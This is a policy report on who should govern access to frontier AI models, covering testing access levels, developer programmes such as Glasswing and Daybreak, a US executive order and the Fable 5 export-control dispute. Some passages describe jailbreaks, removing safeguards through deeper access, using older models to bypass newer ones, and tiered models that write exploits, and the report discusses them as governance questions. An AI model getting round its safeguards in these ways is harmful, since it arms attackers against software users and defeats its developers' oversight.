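# Who should govern access to frontier AI models: the roles of developers, safety institutes, governments, independent evaluators and international bodies

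## What model access is and which decisions have to be made about it

Model access is the set of ways in which a person or organisation can use, inspect or change an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models and usually keep the strongest ones closed, which means that customers send text to the model and receive text back over the internet, while the model stays on the company's servers. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer can also choose something in between, such as letting a government laboratory test a model before release or giving a few security firms access some weeks before everyone else.

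Model access governance means deciding which groups get which kind of access to which parts of a model, and on what conditions. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, used the term for an emerging field of research. They found that earlier work dealt mostly with public access, especially the publication of weights, and much less with what a state testing body, an auditor or the developer's own staff should be able to see.

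### Parts of a model, styles of access and access groups

Kembery and colleagues break model access into three elements. *Model aspects* are the parts of a model and the information about it, including code, weights, training data and outputs. *Access styles* are the permissions that come with an aspect, such as permission to sample from a model (send an input and read the output), inspect it, fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data) or modify it directly. *Access groups* are sets of people or bodies with the same access, such as the developer's staff, governments and their testing institutes, outside auditors and business partners, researchers, and the general public.

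A decision about access has to settle all three, so "releasing the model" is too vague to count as one. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, give the example of a company that shares the weights with a state safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through a controlled interface, and offers the public a chat window. They call such a combination an access regime. To make the choices visible, they propose a grid with user groups down the side and access styles along the top, from a chat interface to downloadable weights. The company would mark each cell separately, based on whether the evidence suggests that giving that group that access is safe and useful, suggests that it would do more harm than good, or is too limited to tell.

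The elements are less separate in practice than they appear on the grid. A user allowed to see one part of a model can sometimes work out facts about another, so a developer may reveal more than it meant to.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers describe the depth of their access with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied these terms to AI audits, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) gives a more recent version with examples.

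With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The model tested may differ from the one customers get. For example, a tester might ask a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, about cyberattacks to learn what the model can do when it does not refuse.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or a limited ability to adjust them. For example, a tester might be able to read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. The tester can then use these probabilities to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is, instead of asking the same question several hundred times and counting how often that answer appears.

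With white-box access, a tester can see and change everything, including the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. The tester could alter the activations mid-computation to see whether this reveals an ability that ordinary questions had not.

Researchers disagree about where one level of access ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, together with helpful-only models, source code, logs and internal documents. The term "grey-box access" in an agreement may therefore mean different things. Experts at a May 2026 meeting of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, still had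 no shared operational definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

### Access for testing and access for use

These terms describe access for testing, which differs from access for use, although a single decision about a new model often involves both. Testers want the safeguards off so that they can find the worst a model can do, but developers normally want them on when people are using the model to get work done.

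Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing of a product already on sale is a poor substitute for pre-deployment testing (testing before release). Safeguards on the public product can hide the model's real abilities, and limits on the number of queries can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. By the time anyone finds a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it.

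The argument over who should get to use a model early is most developed in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first, because defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can exploit them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to give defenders an advantage. Developers would promote the widest possible use of low-risk capabilities. For riskier ones, they would manage access by checking who the users are and what they do. For the most dangerous, they would deny access by default and admit only a few vetted defenders. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer gives vetted security researchers and open-source programmers an agent built on a model that can identify complex vulnerabilities in code, before the general release.

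Testing an unreleased model delays its early use by defenders, unless both groups get access at the same time. Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the US government may receive a participating developer's model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

### Six tasks from the end of training to release

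Any arrangement for governing access must assign six tasks: setting access standards, granting access, testing, deciding on release and early users, checking those decisions, and withdrawing access. Following one model is the easiest way to see where these tasks arise.

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software, and only the developer's staff can use it so far. Before outsiders can test it, someone has to set the **access standards**: which version testers get, how far they may look inside it, which documents come with it, and how long they have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had one week.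 The public cannot always read the standards. In mid-October 2026 the US administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

**Granting access** means choosing the testers, opening accounts for them, supplying the helpful-only version if the standard calls for it, and switching off the filters that would otherwise block their questions. At present the developer nearly always does this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion.

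The next step is **testing**. In this example, the testers want to know whether the model can only spot flaws or can also write working attacks on them. The developer will run its own tests at the same time and may keep changing the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the version tested can be quite different from the version that reaches customers, which is a reason to track the changes.

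If the tests show that the model can write working attacks, someone has to **decide whether to release it and who gets it first**. The model could stay inside the company, go to a small group of defenders, or go to everybody with stronger safeguards. If it goes to a small group, that group needs criteria for membership. Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust.

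**Checking those decisions** means asking whether the test results justified the release. Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers cannot judge how much weight to give a clean result without knowing what access the testers had, so Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods. A checker also needs the developer's unpublished results, or at least some assurance about them. In one case that Charnock and colleagues describe, OpenAI told the independent evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This gave METR some assurance, but it had to take the statement on trust.

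If criminals find a way round the safeguards a few weeks after release, someone must decide on **withdrawing access**, either from particular users or from everyone. This is technically simple with a closed model but impossible once the weights have been published. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Kembery and Reed want companies to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would grant or revoke access, partly to protect users whose work depends on a model they could lose.

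One body can do several of these tasks, but some combinations can create a conflict of interest. For example, a developer that checks its own release decisions has a commercial reason to find them sound.

### The bodies that could take on the tasks

Developers train the models, hold the weights and know the most about the models. They can carry out all six tasks without permission unless a law or a government stops them.

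State institutes are government technical bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before their public release and advises policymakers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners for pre-deployment testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

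National security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, can contribute classified knowledge of threats. Regulators, by contrast, have statutory powers over companies, as the European Commission does under the EU's AI Act of 2024.

Independent evaluators are separate from both the developers and the state. METR measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on safety and security audits. International bodies include the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a network that links the state institutes.

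### The harm from too much access and from too little

Kembery and colleagues base their case on the claim that allowing too much or too little access is harmful. Someone who can see or change more of a model may find it easier to remove its safeguards. In 2024 a cleverly worded prompt was enough to get round the safeguards of most leading models. Kembery and colleagues thought that later models might resist such prompts but still be vulnerable to people with deeper access, such as those who can see the models' internal reasoning. Attackers might also use an older, unprotected model to get round a newer one's safeguards.

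Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because people can copy them to any country and keep them for as long as they like. A poor decision in one place therefore creates a risk everywhere. The developer can also no longer see who is using the model and for what, so publishing the weights can leave governments knowing less about its use.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. Kembery and colleagues give the example of languages with little training text. If only a few groups may fine-tune a model, speakers of such a language may be unable to improve the model for themselves, and the gains go to people the technology already serves well. Fewer people then make the decisions about AI, too. Restriction also hinders safety research. If present models are fairly harmless and future ones are not, now is the time to study models closely, and researchers without access miss that opportunity.

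A developer that restricts access too tightly can relax its rules later, but it cannot recall weights it published too early. This favours widening access in steps, through interfaces that the developer can close again, and Kembery and colleagues recommend building more of them. But research time lost to delay cannot be recovered either. The size of these effects is unclear. Kembery and colleagues concede that work in the field has relied on theoretical risks and benefits because data are lacking, and they add no measurements of their own.

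But they doubt that matters will go well if left alone. Companies' duties to their shareholders may conflict with caution, AI legislation is controversial and slow, and countries have not agreed on an approach.

### The recommendations of 2024

Their recommendations address four kinds of body, each with its own timetable, and international bodies get twice as long as the others.

| Addressee | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
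|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation organisations | 6 months: measure how each access style affects harmful capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks and later enhancement of the model | 12 months: compare users of different skill and resources, from novices to experts | 18 months and beyond: study long-term trends in enhancement before irreversible steps such as publishing weights |
| Frontier AI companies | 6 months: extend safety tests to access styles; commit to offering a style only after judging it low-risk | 12 months: publish criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access | 18 months and beyond: support, and consider funding, research on the effects of access |
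| Governments | 6 months: support national testing bodies; consult companies on regulation | 12 months: study effects on the economy and on cybersecurity | 18 months and beyond: consider regulation; help those who lose access |
| International bodies | 12 months: host discussions among member states, for instance at AI summits | 24 months: encourage states to require good practice from companies | 36 months and beyond: support joint commitments, shared testing and verifiable agreements |

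This programme puts gathering evidence before making rules. Binding law appears only in the third stage for governments, and only as something to consider. The order is reasonable if the studies are done before anyone has to make the large decisions. But in the spring of 2026, the experts at the RUSI meeting still described current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

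The table also leaves open whose assessment prevails if evaluators, companies and governments disagree about the risks of different access styles. All three are supposed to assess those risks, or help others to assess them, within the first six months. In an appendix on open problems, Kembery and colleagues ask which organisations are best placed to play which roles, but they do not answer the question.

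Existing research addresses part of the question of who should govern access. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, drew on the evaluation regimes of nine other industries to ask whether governments should test advanced AI themselves, rely on private evaluators or do both. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compared governments, companies and third parties as designers of tests, using criteria that included conflicts of interest and the necessary skills. Both papers concern evaluation, and deciding who should test a model does not settle who should choose its first users or withdraw their access.

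In July 2026 the US administration began to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked the two companies to let US agencies review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. By 11 October the White House had reversed a decision to block British testers, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

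## The view that developers should decide who gets access

On this view, the company that trained a model should decide who tests it, who uses it first and who loses access. Outsiders can help, but on the company's terms. The main arguments appear in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements explaining their restricted releases of 2026.

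### The developers' case

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, what they have tested and where problems are likely. Under most company safety frameworks, they first test whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" this internal work.

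Outsiders can confirm the developer's results, for example by rerunning the tests on which a model fell just below a threshold. They can also apply their own methods, such as trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would, and supply expertise the company lacks, especially in classified fields. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reruns often reveal subtle but important problems, including errors in the original testing. But it leaves the timing and depth of outside work to developers, and notes that few outside bodies can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

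Knowing a model well is a good reason for the developer to test it, but a weaker reason for the developer to decide on its release. That decision also depends on how much risk other people should bear, and a developer has no special knowledge of that.

Developers also argue that every outside account on a model with reduced safeguards creates a security risk, and that they run the servers and can watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledged that such models carry extra risks, both from users who misuse them and from models that act in ways nobody intended. OpenAI required individual users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September.

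A developer can also change access to a closed model quickly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) caps the number of people who may use the most permissive versions of its models. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can do this without a hearing or new regulation.

A developer can also reward careful users by offering a more permissive model to customers who prove more about who they are, secure their accounts better and show that they have permission to test the systems they work on. A law that simply allowed or banned a model would not give customers this incentive to be careful.

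### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of a developer making these choices. By April 2026 the company had a model it believed could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it decided against a general release. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

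The partners were to look for and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for example, had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

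Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). The model had therefore overstated the danger in about three out of eight cases, mostly by rating real flaws too highly.

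Repairs were much slower, with patches for only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

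The contrast with Mozilla makes the last point believable. If that point is right, who got the model mattered less for open-source software than the shortage of people to fix its flaws. Anthropic later published a ledger of its findings, which let the security firm VulnCheck examine them. VulnCheck questioned whether the flaws were as severe as Anthropic's model had rated them.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

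This criterion is sensible, but Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders could not check how consistently the company had applied it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, the company announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model. Anthropic had presumably been working on this design for some time. But it had not said in either the May update or the June announcement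 how safeguards would have to perform before a release, so readers could not tell what had changed that week.

In October Anthropic opened a broader application process with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest one. The table summarises Anthropic's published rules.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main conditions | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
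| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and basic account security; no default cap on users | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in attempts; writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) | Organisations | Evidence of professional security work, background checks; up to 75 users | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, joint review with the US government; up to 25 users | None set |

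Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for vetted users, and Fable 5.2, for the public, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every tier of access. It normally also keeps records of use to look for misuse, for 30 days by default according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI started with a wider group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how, in April, the company was moving away from limiting what its models could do and towards checking who was using them. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams through identity checks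 and other objective criteria, and to automate more of the process over time. But its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a user who wants to check a repair for a published flaw and asks for a working exploit. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that scans for the affected software. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If this user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack.

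In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose model without the external filters that screen requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

OpenAI tested its access levels with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Access to help with the most dangerous work therefore depends almost entirely on who gets into Red. The previous cyber model had completed 57.3%, and OpenAI reduced refusals after researchers complained about them. Developers cite such quick adjustments as an advantage of staged release.

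OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. In November it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers and said that all Red customers would get it within weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to write exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The researchers also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

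### Access rules and the 2024 proposal

The companies had far fewer procedures for granting access in 2024, when Kembery and Reed described their access decisions as ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. Anthropic's safety framework had recently begun to mention access controls and a tiered system. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out no procedure for deciding how to release a model and to whom.

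Kembery and Reed proposed that each company add a "Responsible Access Policy" to its framework, with at least three parts:

- tests of what a model can do under each style of access;
- an assessment of the risks that different kinds of user present;
- commitments, made in advance, on when to grant or revoke access.

The company would also state how strong the evidence must be and who is accountable for the decision. If the evidence was unclear, it could first run the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored interface. For each major decision, it would report the tests, the expected risks and benefits, and what would change its mind.

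The companies now do some of the testing. OpenAI has compared Sol, Blue and Red to measure how much more a model will do at each level of access. It also rates its general and cyber models separately under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic publishes some results for Mythos 5.2 alongside those for Fable 5.2. Kembery and Reed also wanted companies to study how much harm a novice or an expert could do with each level of access, but these tests provide little evidence about that.

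Developers have made more progress on classifying users. Anthropic lists the evidence that each kind of applicant needs, including the number of certified testers a small firm must employ. OpenAI's August announcement names the types of check but gives no comparable list. Google also separates vetted defenders from the public. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind Program offers defenders the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, but does not say how Google selects them.

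Advance commitments remain the weakest part of developer control over access. Anthropic states that it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This statement at least includes a reason for restricting access, but the detailed rules are on a customer-support page that the company can revise whenever it likes.

OpenAI's ratings of its models do not determine who gets access to them. In August it postponed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", one level above its predecessor, and released it to selected customers. Both decisions may have been right, since a small release carries less risk than a general one, but a customer or government could not have predicted them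 from the rating alone.

### Commercial interests

The most obvious objection is that developers profit from releasing models early. Kembery and Reed warn that a company might prefer access rules that bring in the most customers, even if those rules also help malicious users. Cybersecurity is a growing market, and Shao reports that OpenAI sees it as an important way to win more business customers.

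Developers can answer that they have held models back at some cost to themselves. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI delayed Astra, which is real evidence that they do not always release models as soon as they can. But a restricted release also earns money. Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output once their credits ran out. Axios observed that selective access let both companies limit dangerous capabilities while still selling them, at a time when both were considering stock-market listings. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if caution meant losing a customer to a rival.

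Critics also object that developers choose their own examiners. The Frontier Model Forum replies that good assessors need independent judgement, and that those who use their own methods can find what the company missed. Yet the company can decide whom to invite, when, and how thoroughly they may examine the model. A later part of this report covers how often developers have admitted outside testers.

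Glasswing suggests that outside examination is most valuable for decisions about access. Anthropic worked with the firms that checked its open-source findings, but each report then went to the software's maintainers, who could see for themselves whether the flaw was real. Nobody is in a similar position to check whether the right organisations got the model, or whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for the public.

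The third complaint is that developers pick commercial winners. In the two months after Glasswing began, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access, and Axios described the two companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. For example, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use Mythos Preview months before most of their competitors.

Both companies have replies. Anthropic chose its June group based on how much damage an attack could do, and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. Its October rules let individual researchers apply for the lowest tier and give small testing firms a route into the middle one. OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others that protect essential services.

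Published criteria and open applications address much of the complaint about who can get access. Later entrants still start months behind, however, and in a field where models improve several times a year, an early start may be most of the advantage. Subsidies make access cheaper for those who might otherwise go without, but the developer still chooses who receives them. Anthropic itself suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

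### Who holds the six tasks

If developers govern access, they are responsible for all six tasks. They set the access standards, grant access and do most of the testing, with state institutes and independent evaluators contributing by invitation. They decide on release and pick the early users. They check those decisions through internal governance, though they may ask an outsider to confirm a particular claim. They also withdraw access under terms they wrote. Anthropic already departs from this in one way, by reviewing every application for its highest tier together with the US government.

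## The view that national security agencies should see models first

A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws, but it may not know which of those flaws foreign spies are already exploiting. National security agencies sometimes do know, so on this view they should examine a powerful model before anyone else outside the company and help choose who gets it next. The US government adopted this approach in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, it used a different power to force two models offline.

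### The security case

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It can compare a model's behavior with the methods of real attackers, many of which are secret. It can also learn how a model performs against systems that companies may not normally test. The law firm HSF Kramer cites a June news report that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems.

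Early access also gives the agencies time to warn defenders. If a model finds a way into a power company's software, the government can press for a fix before criminals get a similar model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI models with sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. Dozens of countries already coordinate export controls on these technologies.

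Governments can also act in ways that developers cannot. They can prosecute people who misuse a model, and they can stop a company from supplying a dangerous technology to foreigners even if the company thinks it is safe.

Many critics of the US government's conduct accept the idea of security review before a model's release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls such review reasonable in principle because governments have reviewed dual-use technologies for decades. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

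The case is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons, where the agencies know things that others do not. It is weaker for deciding when the public should get a model, because that also depends on the benefits of release. The agencies are also customers, and three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing them to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may prefer that others get it late, so some proposals would separate the NSA's roles.

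### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Section 3 of the order, which deals with access to new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with other parts of the government.

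The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The agencies set a threshold on the benchmark, and the NSA director decides whether a model meets it. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House and the head of CISA. A model that meets the threshold is called a "covered frontier model".

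A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order calls for protecting the developer's secrets during this period, including from leaks by government staff. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

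The 30 days therefore come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before release to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long these partners may have exclusive access. In theory, a model could stay restricted to them indefinitely.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Under Section 5(c), a common clause in executive orders, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government.

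Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini pointed out in WSGR Data Advisor that an intelligence agency makes the designation, while a civilian regulator would normally have set such a threshold through public rulemaking. They also noted that the order sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing test results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer would struggle to contest a designation, they wrote, because it may not know the standard. They added that the disclaimer about licensing does not mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

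Supporters of the order also found gaps in it. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Rosen and O'Brien welcomed the classified benchmark and closer work with industry. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon might escape review. Their colleague Theo Bearman noted that independent evaluators had no apparent role, even though government testers might not keep up with the number of new models. O'Brien wanted the NSA to examine models that companies keep for internal use, since the most capable models often run inside a company long before release.

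### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. The agencies had until August to write the framework, so its rules did not yet exist. But officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

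Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way round its safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody.

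The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's position as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were the last resort.

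Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. Before release, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

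They also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless, and a separate source familiar with the calls said it had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

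Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write one working demonstration of an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write it too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but it published none, so outsiders could not check its case.

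In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's testers and export officials may have disagreed about the model, or CAISI may have formed its view only after the letter.

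### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*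 (2026) reports that Lutnick cited that risk, naming China and Russia among others. But his letter applied to every foreign national, not just those from the countries listed in the military-intelligence rule.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this requires a release of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules.

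Commerce could reply that a model's answers can transfer its technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of extracting a technology with a lot of work has therefore not been enough to bring it under the rule.

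Rozenshtein suggests another route. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. This would be a reasonable basis for controlling dangerous answers, but it fits the June letter less well, because Lutnick demanded a licence for the models as a whole, whatever the customer asked.

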